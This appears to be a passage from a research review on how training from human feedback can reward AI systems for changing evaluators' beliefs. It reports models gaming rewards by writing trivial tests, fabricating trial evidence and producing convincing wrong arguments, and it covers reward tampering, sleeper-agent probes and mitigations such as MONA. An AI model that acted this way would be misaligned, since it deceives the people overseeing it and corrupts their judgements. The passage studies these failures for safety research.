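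Suppose the ground is firm but a person believes it is slippery. One route takes 11 steps and passes a single tile beside a hole. Another takes 17 steps and stays clear of the holes. With the game's values, and ignoring the discount on later rewards, the short route is worth 10 − 11 = −1 and the long one 10 − 17 = −7, so the short route is better by 6. The person, however, expects a one-in-three chance of losing 100 on the short route, so they value it at about −34 and judge the long route better by about 27.

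A learning system that assumes the person's beliefs are correct has to explain the 27-point preference as if the person knew the ground was firm and nobody would slip. If the routes differ only in length, the system infers that the six extra steps are worth 27 points, or 4.5 each, although the person actually values each step at −1 point. The learned reward therefore represents a false fear of the edge as a liking for long walks, and a policy trained on it would take extra steps to increase its reward.

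If the system can also assign a value to tiles beside holes, it could instead infer a penalty of 33 for standing on one. It would then get the value of a step right but mistake a belief about danger for a dislike of the tiles themselves, so the policy would avoid them even where everybody knows the ground is firm. More choices from the same person would not reveal the mistake, because they would only make the estimate of the 27-point gap more precise.

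The evaluator of the leaking server makes the opposite error and is too confident rather than too fearful. The sawtooth explanation raises their estimated return for the restart to 9.7. A system that assumes they understood the chart will then infer that they like nightly restarts, and it might schedule restarts on other servers too.

The damage a false belief does depends on how much it changes behaviour. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models (2022)* tests this with simulated people who underestimate the chance of moving in an unintended direction. The error in the inferred reward followed the change in their behaviour more closely than it followed the size of their false belief. For example, a person who greatly overestimates the danger of walking near an edge won't mislead the system if the safest route is also the shortest.

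### When the inferred preference is reversed

A person's false belief can even make a system learn the opposite of what they want, as Gong and Zhang (2020) show in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*. In their simulation, a robot moves around a grid of 49 squares with a reward in one corner and a penalty in another. A simulated person rates its moves but wrongly believes that the up and down commands are swapped. If the reward is at the top, this person approves of the "down" command, expecting it to move the robot up. A system with a correct model of the commands will infer that the person wants the robot at the bottom.

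Both tested methods that assumed the person's beliefs were correct converged on the opposite of the true reward. A method that estimated the person's beliefs along with their preferences found the right direction, with about half the reward error (12.2, against 26.7 and 23.3 for the other two).

Gong and Zhang then tried this with real people. A robot had to fetch coffee, sometimes in the rain, and could use an umbrella to stay dry but risked spilling the coffee. Some participants watched a humanoid robot and others watched a mobile robot do the same things in seven demonstrations. The researchers had made the humanoid less likely to spill, but participants rated its risk of spilling higher, at 3.58 out of 5 compared with 2.92 for the mobile robot (p = 0.047). They also said they cared more about the humanoid getting wet (3.67 compared with 2.83).

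When the researchers assumed that participants' beliefs were correct, their algorithm inferred from the ratings that people cared more about the mobile robot getting wet. When the algorithm also estimated those beliefs, it recovered the preference participants had stated. The evidence is thin because the study had only 12 valid responses for each robot and used one question to establish what people really wanted. Still, the robot's appearance was enough to give participants a false belief without anyone misleading them.

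Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, found a similar failure with demonstrations. Standard methods could not learn the right reward from simulated users who misunderstood how their actions worked, but succeeded once the researchers had first estimated the users' beliefs. Estimating beliefs and preferences together is harder, because many combinations of the two produce the same ratings. For example, the person on the long route could fear the edge or enjoy walking. Gong and Zhang acknowledge that their method depends on built-in assumptions to choose between such combinations.

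### Beliefs about the agent

A person can understand the environment correctly and still misjudge the agent's abilities. Dandekar and colleagues propose that people judge a short clip of behaviour partly by what they expect the agent to achieve next. For example, a clip that ends near a cliff edge looks promising to someone who thinks the agent is sure-footed, but alarming to someone who thinks it is clumsy.

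The videos in the driving experiment affected feedback much less than the Elfie texts did. This may be partly because the Elfie texts stated the belief outright, whereas viewers of the videos had to infer what the car could do.

Dandekar and colleagues also derive a limit on how much such beliefs can cost. Under the conditions of their theorem, the final policy falls short by at most

δ / (1 − γ)

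Here δ measures the mismatch between the person's beliefs about the agent and an ideal set of beliefs, and γ is the discount factor, the weight of each step's reward relative to the step before. Assuming that the agent will act perfectly is not always ideal. If the agent will stumble, a person who expects it not to may reward it for approaching an edge it cannot handle. The possible loss is ten times the mismatch when γ is 0.9 and a hundred times when γ is 0.99. On long tasks, even a small misjudgement of the agent's abilities can therefore allow a large loss.

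## Which training arrangements reward a changed evaluator

Shaheen and colleagues wrote the texts about slippery ground themselves, so the changed feedback could not reward a policy for writing them. A policy learns to change beliefs only if training credits the resulting reward to the output that changed them. Training assigns credit over a limited span, such as one response or one conversation, so a high reward makes the outputs within that span more likely but does not reinforce earlier ones.

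Suppose the agent on the leaking server spends one turn teaching the user to read memory charts. The user wanted a fix rather than a lesson, and values this turn 1 point less than a turn of ordinary work. On the next turn, the agent reports the nightly restart and shows the sawtooth chart. Because of the lesson, the user values the restart at 9.7 instead of 5.2. Compared with ordinary work, teaching the lesson raises the agent's reward by 3.5 points if training counts both turns, but lowers it by 1 point if training counts only the lesson's own turn.

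### Tracing a reward through a belief

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, analyse such situations with causal influence diagrams. A diagram has one kind of node for the system's decisions, another for the utilities that training maximises, and a third for everything else. Arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. In one of their examples, a recommender system chooses posts to get clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, and also by changing the user's opinions:

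posts → clicks

posts → opinions → clicks

A system has an *instrumental control incentive* over a variable if changing that variable is a means to a higher score. Such an incentive is possible exactly when a chain of arrows in the diagram runs from the decision, through the variable, to a utility. To test whether the incentive actually exists, one can hold the decision's other effects fixed, let the variable alone respond to the decision, and see whether the expected score changes.

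In the server example, the agent's message affects the evaluator's belief, which affects the rating. If the restart and the chart stay the same and only the belief changes, the rating rises, so the agent has an incentive to change the belief. This test doesn't depend on whether the new belief is true, so an honest explanation also affects the rating through the evaluator's belief.

### One response or a whole conversation

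In ordinary RLHF for language models, each rating covers a single response. The evaluator reads the explanation along with the answer, changes their mind while reading, and then rates both together. Training credits that rating to every word, so an explanation that wins approval becomes more likely. Developers can get a similar effect without credit assignment by generating several responses and keeping the one evaluators like best.

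Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a mathematical framework for people whose judgements an AI system can change. The reward for an action depends on the person's "cognitive state", which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the system's actions can alter that state. They compare ordinary RLHF to an objective they call final reward:

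final reward = sum over all steps of the step's value, as judged from the person's state at the end

Here each step adds a piece of text, and the end comes when the evaluator finishes reading. The comparison assumes that evaluators begin reading each response in the same state, unaffected by the previous one.

When a user rates a conversation only at its end, the rating covers every turn. Conversations that contain the lesson about charts get higher ratings on average, so training reinforces the lesson even though it came well before the chart. The user also judges the lesson using the beliefs it gave them, and may no longer mind the time it took.

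If the user instead rates each turn, the result depends on how far training looks ahead:

credit for a turn = its own reward + γ × the next turn's reward + γ² × the reward after that + …

When γ is 0, training credits the lesson only with its own poor rating. Training favours the lesson once γ exceeds about 0.22, because the later gain of 4.5, discounted by γ, then outweighs the loss of 1. At a γ of 0.9, this would hold even if the chart appeared 14 turns after the lesson. Even with γ at 0 in training, developers still favour the lesson if they compare several versions of the model and release the one whose users are happiest at the end of a conversation.

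In a starker example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories, which he initially hates. He values the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each later one at +100. If training adds up Bob's reactions as they happen, it rewards influencing him when there are at least three steps. Final reward favours influencing him even when there is only one step, because only the converted Bob's judgment counts.

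A longer span does not always make the problem worse. Carroll and colleagues point out that a recommender that looks only one step ahead will favour clickbait, which raises engagement immediately but erodes trust later, while one that looks further ahead may learn to avoid it. Similarly, a user who accepts the sawtooth rule and then sees the server crash may give a worse rating than one who never heard the rule. A policy can learn from this only if the user gives the rating after the crash.

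### The same evaluators over many rounds

Evaluators who judge a policy's work for weeks may remember what they learned from its explanations. But ordinary RLHF rewards each response only for its own rating. If an explanation in the first round leads evaluators to give higher ratings in the tenth, the tenth-round responses receive the extra reward, and the original explanation receives none of it.

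Selection can still reward explanations that change what the evaluator believes. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied learners that can improve their results by changing the data they later receive. They call an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as though it were absent, and revealed if a change to the training method lets the learner respond to it.

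One of their tests has the same structure as the lesson about charts. At every step, an agent either cooperates or defects. Cooperating costs half a point immediately and adds one point to the next step's reward. The researchers set γ to 0, so the agent should learn to defect, and with ordinary training it almost always did. They then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. Each learner was still trained only on immediate reward, but those that happened to cooperate scored higher over time and were copied more often.

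A loop of this kind arises when a developer trains several versions of a policy, gives each its own group of evaluators, and keeps the version with the best ratings after ten rounds. A version that taught its evaluators the sawtooth rule in the first round has an advantage in the other nine. If all the versions share one pool of evaluators, teaching the rule helps the other versions just as much.

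Krueger and colleagues tested a remedy based on this idea, context swapping, which rotates the learners through different copies of the environment so that one learner's investment benefits the next. It reduced cooperation to nearly normal levels in most of their simple tests, but failed in their simulation of news recommendation, where population-based training had made users' interests change faster and further.

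Even without an outer loop, a short-sighted learner can mistake a correlation for a benefit. In three of five Q-learning runs, again with γ at 0, agents kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. An agent that tends to repeat its actions cooperates mostly when it has just cooperated, which is also when rewards are higher, so it overestimates the reward from cooperating. A reward model trained on ratings from many rounds could make the same error. If most responses with the sawtooth explanation come from later rounds, when evaluators already believe it, the reward model may attribute to each new explanation approval that earlier ones produced.

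The choice of what to measure can also lengthen the period over which training rewards an agent's effects. Carroll and colleagues prove that, with accurate enough predictions, a recommender can converge on the same behaviour as long-horizon reinforcement learning if it picks each item by its predicted effect on a long-term measure, such as total viewing time in a session, and retrains on the results. An agent that developers train one response at a time, to maximise the chance that a customer is still satisfied next month, could learn to influence the customer over time.

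### Reward tampering and belief tampering

An agent tampers with its reward if it gets a higher score by interfering with the process that produces the score. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, used influence diagrams to find designs that remove the incentive to do this. Their analysis holds the intended reward fixed and asks whether the agent can gain by altering the reward function in use or the information fed into it. With a human evaluator, the intended reward can change too, because the agent's messages can change what the evaluator believes and therefore what they reward. Belief tampering occurs when an agent influences the evaluator's beliefs in this way and the developers did not intend it. Adding those beliefs to the diagrams shows which designs still remove the incentive to tamper.

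In one design, the agent judges all future outcomes by its current reward function, so changing the function later brings no direct gain. But an agent that foresees a change can still gain by preventing it. If, for example, its current reward function favours restarting servers, evaluators might drop that preference on learning that restarts hide leaks. A message that keeps them from learning this also keeps the later reward function in favour of restarts, so the agent will go on restarting servers, which its current reward function scores highly.

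An agent that plans as if its reward function will never change has no incentive to change its evaluator. But that assumption is false, and the agent may behave erratically when developers do update the function. Carroll and colleagues add that judging everything by a person's initial state can lock that state in. For example, if someone is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns their preferences, the system will keep them a conspiracy theorist.

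Another design has no stored reward function and treats human feedback as evidence about what people really want. A system built this way gains nothing by falsifying the evidence, as long as what people want stays fixed. But if the target is the evaluator's current judgement, changing the evaluator's beliefs is the most direct way to succeed. A system that could separate the evaluator's values from their beliefs would avoid this problem, but it cannot do so from ratings alone.

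The agent could also optimise the reward function that it *would* have learned if it had followed some fixed, safe policy. Its real messages cannot affect what evaluators would have believed in that case, so it cannot change the reward function by influencing them. But predicting those beliefs requires a good model of how messages change what people believe, and building one might mean exposing people to the manipulation that the design is meant to prevent.

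### A fresh policy and the judgements it inherits

Developers can break the chain more simply by training a new policy after each round of feedback. Suppose evaluators read policy A's explanations, come to believe the sawtooth rule and rate A's work. The developers retire A and use the ratings to train policy B from the original starting model. The changed beliefs affect B's reward but not A's, so training doesn't reward A for changing them. Anthropic trained an early assistant this way, although its aim was a more robust reward model. One drawback is that the agent must finish its work before it gets any feedback, which rules out methods in which the person and the agent learn from each other during a task.

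This removes A's incentive to change its evaluators' beliefs, but B still trains on a reward model fitted to their altered judgements. Evaluators who believe the sawtooth rule choose the restart over the repair about 79% of the time, even without an explanation. The reward model therefore scores the restart 1.3 points higher, and B will learn to restart servers without having persuaded anybody. Adding new evaluators only partly fixes this. If half the comparisons come from people who never heard the rule and choose the restart 4% of the time, the restart is chosen about 41% of the time overall. The repair then scores higher again, but by only about 0.35 points, compared with 3.2 for the new evaluators alone.

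B can also learn to write the explanation if the reward model has learned to score it highly. B's message then receives a stored score without a person judging it, so by the test for a control incentive, B has nothing to gain by changing anyone's beliefs. But B will still write the text that changed beliefs before, and that text may mislead the next person who reads it. Retraining therefore prevents a policy from benefiting from changed beliefs over several rounds, but does not remove the reward for persuasion within a single response.

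Fitting a new reward model may not undo the damage either. Carroll and colleagues note that if a system has locked in people's preferences, they may express those same preferences when asked again. New evaluators would not start with the old belief, but they could learn it from the explanations in B's responses.

The benefit also depends on how independent the new policy is of earlier ones. If B starts from A's weights or learns from A's best-rated responses, it inherits A's habits whether or not training rewards them. And if developers repeatedly keep the training recipe whose policies the same evaluators rate highest, the recipes are still under selection even though every policy is new.

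### Leaving beliefs out of the reward

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose removing one chain from the objective and leaving the others. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action; people's political beliefs are one of their examples. They then train the agent on

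reward = value of the action, with the delicate part as it would have been under a default action

In a small game, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. The path-specific objective scores every action in training as if the person were still on the path, so pushing gains nothing and the agent goes the long way round.

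For the server, this would mean scoring the restart using the evaluator's beliefs from before they read the message. The restart's estimate would stay at 5.2, and the repair would score higher. However, an honest explanation would earn nothing either. If the agent had repaired the leak and the sawtooth came from a garbage collector, the evaluator's estimate would stay at 4.2, although the work is worth 9. Carroll and colleagues raise a similar objection, that objectives of this type give up on the system helping people reach better views than they would have reached without it.

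To avoid that loss, developers would have to divide beliefs into delicate ones that the reward ignores and ordinary ones that explanations may change. Beliefs about one chart, memory charts in general and the agent's competence are so closely connected that it is hard to see how to separate them. They must also choose a default, such as a trusted policy's behaviour or the beliefs people started with.

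The effect is also hard to measure. Experiments can identify path-specific effects over a single step, and a developer could estimate the immediate effect of a message by having other evaluators rate the same work without it. Farquhar and colleagues explain that beyond one step, experiments are not enough and the developer needs extra assumptions or a simulator.

Finally, removing the incentive to change beliefs makes an agent safe only if those beliefs are *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing them rarely do harm. Farquhar and colleagues tested the objective on the simulated news recommender that Krueger's group had used. Users' interests drifted more slowly and accuracy barely fell, but the drift continued. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw. A policy that picked up the sawtooth remark from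 programmers' forums could likewise keep repeating it without any incentive to.

### Rewarding one step at a time

A different approach shortens the span and lets a person supply the foresight. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train a policy to maximise

immediate reward + approval

at each step, with no credit for anything that happens later. (The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval.) The approval is an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be, made before its consequences are known. The policy can still learn to make long-term plans, but only ones whose steps look sensible to the overseer.

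One MONA experiment trained a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to write tests for a programming problem and then write code to pass them. A grader checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they were thorough. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model wrote correct but trivial tests, then wrote code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, the measured reward was lower, but the code did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

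If each turn of a conversation is one step, MONA gives the lesson about charts no credit for the restart's later rating, so a lesson that the overseer finds useless still goes unrewarded. But the overseer may mistakenly approve of the lesson, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the policy still has an incentive to convince a human rater that its action will turn out well. They also warn that letting the agent explain an action before the overseer approves it can make cheating within that step more likely. MONA therefore protects against persuasion that is rewarded only at a later step, but not when the explanation and the rating belong to the same step.

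MONA also makes systems less capable. AlphaGo, the program that defeated a leading Go player, made a celebrated move that experts at first took for a blunder, and an overseer would probably have rejected it. The researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025 because they thought developers could still detect and correct those systems' cheating. They also argue against showing overseers an action's results before they judge it, because a policy can then gain by manipulating those results. But an evaluator would need to see the results to find out that an explanation was false, so a design that hides them to prevent manipulation leaves evaluators more exposed to false explanations.

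### When the evaluator is a fixed model

A model evaluator with fixed weights does not learn from one judgement to the next, but within a judgement, an explanation can still raise the score of the response containing it. If the evaluator grades a whole conversation, an explanation from the first turn is still in its context when it reads the last. If it grades each turn separately, without seeing the earlier ones, that explanation has no effect on later scores.

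Another of the MONA experiments shows a policy swaying a fixed model. The policy rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. By design, nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision, and a frozen copy of Gemini penalised any mention of it. Under ordinary training, the policy incurred almost no penalties but still conveyed nationality through tone, describing the same finances more sceptically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. MONA prevented this when the approval reward did not depend on the loan's outcome. When the researchers instead had a frozen model make the loan decision and based the approval reward on the result, the policy learned to steer that model through the tone of the rewritten text.

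A fixed grader model does not accumulate false beliefs over many rounds, so teaching it now earns no reward later unless developers give it a memory that lasts between jobs. It also does not learn from its mistakes, so an explanation that fools it once will keep working, whereas a person might eventually notice the crashes. Stored judgements are still a problem if the grader learned from people who had already accepted the sawtooth rule, or if developers use its scores to train the next grader.

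The switch to AI feedback that Lambert describes among newer teams therefore reduces the risk that a policy gradually changes its evaluators' beliefs, but not the risk that a response persuades the evaluator judging it. A program that runs tests on the code has no beliefs to change, but its results are of little use if the policy wrote the tests, as the MONA experiment with trivial tests showed.

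## What training experiments have found

An incentive to persuade matters only if a model learns to exploit it during training. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with human evaluators. After RLHF, evaluators approved the model's wrong answers more often, although its accuracy had hardly changed. A later reanalysis found that the model rarely had enough information to answer correctly, so it could gain little reward except by sounding right.

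### Approval without accuracy

For their main task, Wen and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama-2-7B, to answer questions about long passages. For each question, the model chose between two possible answers and wrote an argument for its choice. The wrong answer was the one that had fooled the most people in earlier testing. The researchers trained the model with two different reward models. The task-specific one learned from people's judgements of answers and arguments in an earlier study of debate. The general one learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two chatbots.

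A second task involved no explanations. The policy wrote a Python program to solve a problem and earned a reward if the program passed the two easiest tests for that problem. The researchers chose this rule to imitate human evaluators, who had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

People then judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. For the passages, 35 experienced readers had the full text and three minutes per question. For the programs, 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. All of them had passed a trial round that screened out careless evaluators and those who blindly agreed with the model, and they earned more money for correct judgements.

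| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false positive rates cover only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so each comparison is between two wrong outputs for the same question. Evaluators did not put in less effort after RLHF. They used the full three minutes on passages both before and after, and spent slightly longer on programs after (558 seconds, up from 540). Between 71% and 90% of evaluators had a higher error rate after RLHF, depending on the task and reward.

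The approval and error figures also give a rough estimate of how acceptance of right answers changed. If half of the policy's answers were right both before and after training, the change in F, the acceptance rate for wrong answers, is the change in approval plus the change in error. The change in H, the acceptance rate for right answers, is the change in approval minus the change in error. By this estimate, F rose by about 17 points and H by only 2 with the general reward model. With the task-specific one, F rose by about 22 points and H fell by about 10, and the evaluators ended up less accurate than a coin toss.

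These figures describe evaluators' verdicts. Evaluators also reported their confidence, and after the AI was trained with RLHF, they endorsed more wrong arguments with complete certainty. The researchers did not ask whether evaluators trusted the AI more, or what they then believed about the passage's subject.

### What made the arguments convincing

Wen and colleagues read the policy's arguments alongside the evaluators' comments. Before RLHF, the policy sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, and evaluators noticed. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent. Kim and colleagues had found that contradictions help readers reject wrong answers, so training on approval seems to have removed a useful clue in this experiment.

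The policy made up evidence both before and after training, but what it made up after training was more relevant and sounded more authoritative. In one case, it used several economic statistics to persuade the evaluator of a wrong answer about open-access publishing (making research free to read). It also quoted real fragments of the passage that appeared to support a wrong answer, which could mislead even a reader who checked the quotation.

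Some arguments contained what the researchers call subtle causal fallacies. One question was how hybrid open-access journals differ from fully open-access ones. The trained policy's argument had three steps: hybrid journals let authors pay to make an article free to read, so they use "green" open access, so the first option must be right. An evaluator found the logic reasonable. But the second step is false, because green open access usually means that authors deposit a copy of their article in a public archive.

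This mistake concerns the meaning of a term, so someone who accepted it would not have learned anything false about cause and effect. The researchers did not test whether evaluators remembered the argument or applied it elsewhere, and they did not count how often each kind of false reasoning appeared. Their examples show that RLHF can produce fluent false reasoning, but they are weak evidence that the evaluators' causal understanding changed.

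The programs misled people even though no explanation came with them. Wrong programs written after RLHF often passed every test an evaluator wrote, while those written before RLHF tended to fail the first test. The later programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely on testing rather than reading the code. In the leaking-server example, producing such programs is closer to tidying the chart than to explaining what a sawtooth means.

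Wen and colleagues also trained policies directly on whether their output was correct, to check whether the imperfect reward was responsible. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less. These policies' arguments were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often answered that they were unsure. Policies apparently do not get much better at persuading people when training does not reward it.

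### A probe that stopped working

A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity instead of its output. MacDiarmid and colleagues built one to catch "sleeper agents", models that researchers train to write flawed code when a trigger appears in the request. They measured how the model's activity differs between opposite answers to a simple question, such as whether it is a helpful AI, and used that difference to score new outputs. The probe scored 99.3% at separating the sleeper agents' good programs from their bad ones, on a scale where guessing scores 50%.

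Wen and colleagues tried an improved version of the sleeper-agent probe on their own trained model, but it did little better than guessing, even after they searched over many settings. One possible reason is that a sleeper agent has two distinct modes of behaviour, and the probe detects which one is active. A model that has drifted towards making convincing mistakes may not have two such modes, and may not represent its wrong answers as wrong. The result suggests that detectors should not be tested only on models deliberately built to misbehave.

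### The missing passages

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to build on this study. When they ran its code, the trained policies gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they trace this to missing text.

The reward models scored the question, the two options and the argument without the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The policy received only the beginning of the passage because the code cut the text to fit a short limit. GPT-4o compared the cut and full versions for the researchers and judged that 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to settle the question. Without that information, a policy can guess the answer and be right about half the time, but it can readily improve only its argument.

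They then reran the version with the general reward model. With the original setup they reproduced the original pattern, in which reward rose and accuracy slipped. Next they gave both the policy and the reward model the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before answering. They also marked which quotations really appeared in the passage, which made invented ones easy to penalise. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72% during training. (A training curve in their appendix shows a rise from 36% to 70%.)

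A further run kept the new model and prompts but removed the passage again. Accuracy stayed near chance, so access to the passage accounts for most of the improvement. Chandna and colleagues report that reward hacking had already disappeared in this run, which they take as a sign that the original result was fragile. But they define reward hacking as rising reward with falling accuracy. This definition excludes a policy whose arguments grow more convincing while its accuracy stays flat, which is close to what Wen and colleagues reported. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and only human evaluators could have settled whether the arguments still misled people.

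They also did not rerun the experiment with the task-specific reward model, which had the same missing passage, or the programming task. The code for the programming task truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which might have encouraged dense code that is hard to read. The truncation is a less serious flaw because most descriptions were complete, so the programming result remains more credible than the others, although it provides the least evidence about explanations.

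Wen and colleagues replied that the information was missing by design. A person with little time cannot check a long article against every answer, and the reward model was meant to have the same limitation. They added that common training software cuts off long inputs. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper mentioned neither choice, and that the human judges in the earlier debate study had other help, such as opposing arguments and verified quotations.

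The defence is stronger for the reward model than for the policy, because many real evaluators judge work without reading its sources. But a developer who wanted correct answers would not knowingly train a policy to answer questions about text it had never seen.

### When nobody can check

The human results still hold even though the reward model did not have the passages. The 35 readers had the full text but were short of time, and the trained arguments misled them regardless of why the policy had learned to write them. What the policy learned from the reward model also worked on these readers, who had no part in its training.

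The study still shows that when the policy cannot find the right answer and the reward model cannot recognise it, RLHF can improve the argument rather than the answer. A coding agent would be in much the same position if it could not find a memory leak and was trained on ratings from people who never open the code. The study does not show that RLHF favours persuasion when the policy can produce correct work, and in the one setting that Chandna and colleagues corrected, RLHF favoured accuracy.

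Neither group paired a policy that could see the whole passage with a reward model that could not. That pairing resembles an expert system working for a less expert evaluator, which is the usual worry about overseeing capable AI. The policy could answer correctly, but it would earn more reward for doing so only if true arguments tended to sound better than false ones. Jones and colleagues found that true arguments had this advantage in some of their conversations, but training might teach a policy to make false arguments sound equally good.

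### Optimising the explanation alone

The results in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, 2024) isolate the effect of explanations more cleanly than Wen's do, because Li and Yin changed only the explanation, whereas RLHF changed everything Wen's policies wrote.

Participants made yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, whether a text was biased, or whether a text was toxic. In each case an AI recommended an answer, and the explanation was a set of scores showing how much each fact or word had supposedly pushed the AI towards it.

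The researchers first recorded how 272 people responded to such explanations, at 15 cases each. They trained a small neural network on those decisions until it could predict what a person would decide from the case, the AI's recommendation and the explanation. It was right 65 to 79% of the time, depending on the task. They then searched for the explanation that would

maximise P(person makes the target decision | case, AI's recommendation, explanation)

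on the condition that its scores still added up in favour of the AI's recommendation. The search started from random numbers and made no use of the AI system itself, so the finished explanation did not have to reflect how the AI had reached its answer. The network here plays the part of a reward model, which an optimiser can query as often as it likes.

In one experiment, the target decisions were deliberately unfair. For example, the explanations pushed people to judge that men earned more than $50,000 and women did not, and that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. New participants saw either these explanations or standard ones, along with the same AI recommendations for the same cases. In three of the four tasks, the errors of those who saw the unfair explanations were significantly more unequal between groups on at least one of two measures.

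In another experiment, the researchers used explanations to steer people toward the answer most likely to be correct, which they estimated by combining people's independent judgements with the AI's. These explanations significantly improved accuracy in three of the four tasks. The same technique could therefore mislead people or help them, depending on the target. In RLHF the target is approval, which favors neither outcome.

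The verdicts changed, but neither experiment found a detectable change in people's reported trust in the AI or in their ratings of how transparent, useful or understandable the explanations were. A developer who monitored evaluators' trust or satisfaction would therefore have noticed nothing unusual.

Causal understanding is harder to assess. Someone who repeatedly sees a high score beside "occupation" might come to believe that occupation largely determines income, or might only use the score to judge the case at hand. Li and Yin did not ask participants what they thought caused income or reoffending, and did not test them afterwards on cases without explanations. The explanations were also numerical scores, which offer far fewer options to search through than persuasive paragraphs do.

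About 4,000 decisions were enough to build a usable model of how people react, while Wen's general reward model was trained on 38,716 comparisons. But Li and Yin chose the targets and deliberately searched for such explanations, whereas a policy in ordinary RLHF would have to come across them among its own attempts.

### Rewarding belief shift directly

Approval is an indirect reward for persuasion. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* removes the indirection by paying a policy for each change in a listener's belief. The setting is a criminal trial from the records of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. The policy plays the prosecutor and has a numbered list of real evidence. Over three rounds it argues for conviction to a judge, played by another language model, which reports its probability of guilt after each round. The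 reward is

reward = final belief − initial belief + 0.1 × format score

where the format score only encourages the policy to lay out its response correctly. A neutral judge starts at 0.5 and a stubborn one at 0.1.

The researchers trained two small Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. Against a stubborn judge, the larger model's average belief shift rose from 0.37 to 0.86 after 100 training steps. The judge starts out 10% sure of guilt, so a shift of 0.86 leaves it about 96% sure. The smaller model's average shift rose from 0.49 to 0.86.

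Against a stubborn judge, the models also invented more evidence after training, an increase from about one piece per trial to more than six, although they had been instructed to be honest about what they presented. In one trial, the trained model cited surveillance video from a pub, decades before such video could have existed. Models trained on the trials also fabricated more in two settings they had not trained on, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

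The judge was unusually easy to deceive with fabricated evidence because its instructions said that the prosecutor might leave evidence out but that any evidence presented was true. Human evaluators are more suspicious, and many would object to the video. The results show how quickly a model can learn to exploit an evaluator's weakness during training, but the amount of fabrication is weak evidence of what would work on people.

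### What went with larger shifts

To see which strategies worked, the researchers used a language model to label 8,800 trials for 42 persuasion strategies, 31 of which they considered acceptable and 11 misaligned. They then correlated each strategy with the judge's final belief, after adjusting for the strength of the evidence in each trial and for how persuasive each prompt and model was overall.

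The strategies most strongly associated with larger shifts in the judge's belief included misrepresenting real evidence, inventing evidence and "belief coercion", which means telling the judge what to conclude, for example that the probability of guilt is now above 90%. Logical argument and anchoring (setting a reference point early on) were also associated with larger shifts. The reward therefore made no distinction between honest and dishonest ways of moving the judge, so training could settle on whichever was easier to find.

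These are correlations, and a policy may use several tactics in the same speech. Belief coercion's success may also depend on the judge being a language model, since repetition alone swayed Moore and colleagues' ordinary simulated listener more than argument did.

The judge changed its estimate of the probability that one defendant was guilty, a belief close to a verdict. The experiment did not measure the judge's trust in the prosecutor or its understanding of how evidence bears on guilt, so the judge could have accepted an invented witness without changing its view of witnesses in general.

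### Did the models know they were fabricating?

The researchers collected invented claims from three stages of training and asked the models whether each was a fact about the case. Sometimes they asked directly, showing the models only the evidence. Other times they replayed the trial up to where the claim had appeared and had the judge ask the prosecutor.

Claims from later in training were easier to recognise as false. But at any level of difficulty, models from later in training were worse at recognising false claims, and they all made more mistakes when still in the role of prosecutor. The model could identify some of its fabrications as false when asked, so those were lies in the ordinary sense, while others were mistakes it failed to notice. This fits the earlier point that a policy can learn to mislead without intending to. It may also help explain why the probe failed, because a detector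 that looks for a model's knowledge of its own falsehoods will miss those the model does not recognise.

### Which safeguards worked

Instructions alone had little effect. Before training began, listing the permitted and forbidden strategies in the prompt reduced the number of misaligned strategies per trial by 6.2% in the smaller model and 13.8% in the larger one. Fine-tuning on 614 clean examples helped more at first. But once training for belief shift began, the models soon returned to the forbidden strategies, even though their written reasoning sometimes acknowledged that these were forbidden.

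Teaching the models to spot fabrication made them almost perfect at identifying invented claims, but they used about as many misaligned strategies per trial as models without this training. If a false claim still earns reward, the ability to identify it gives a model no incentive to leave it out.

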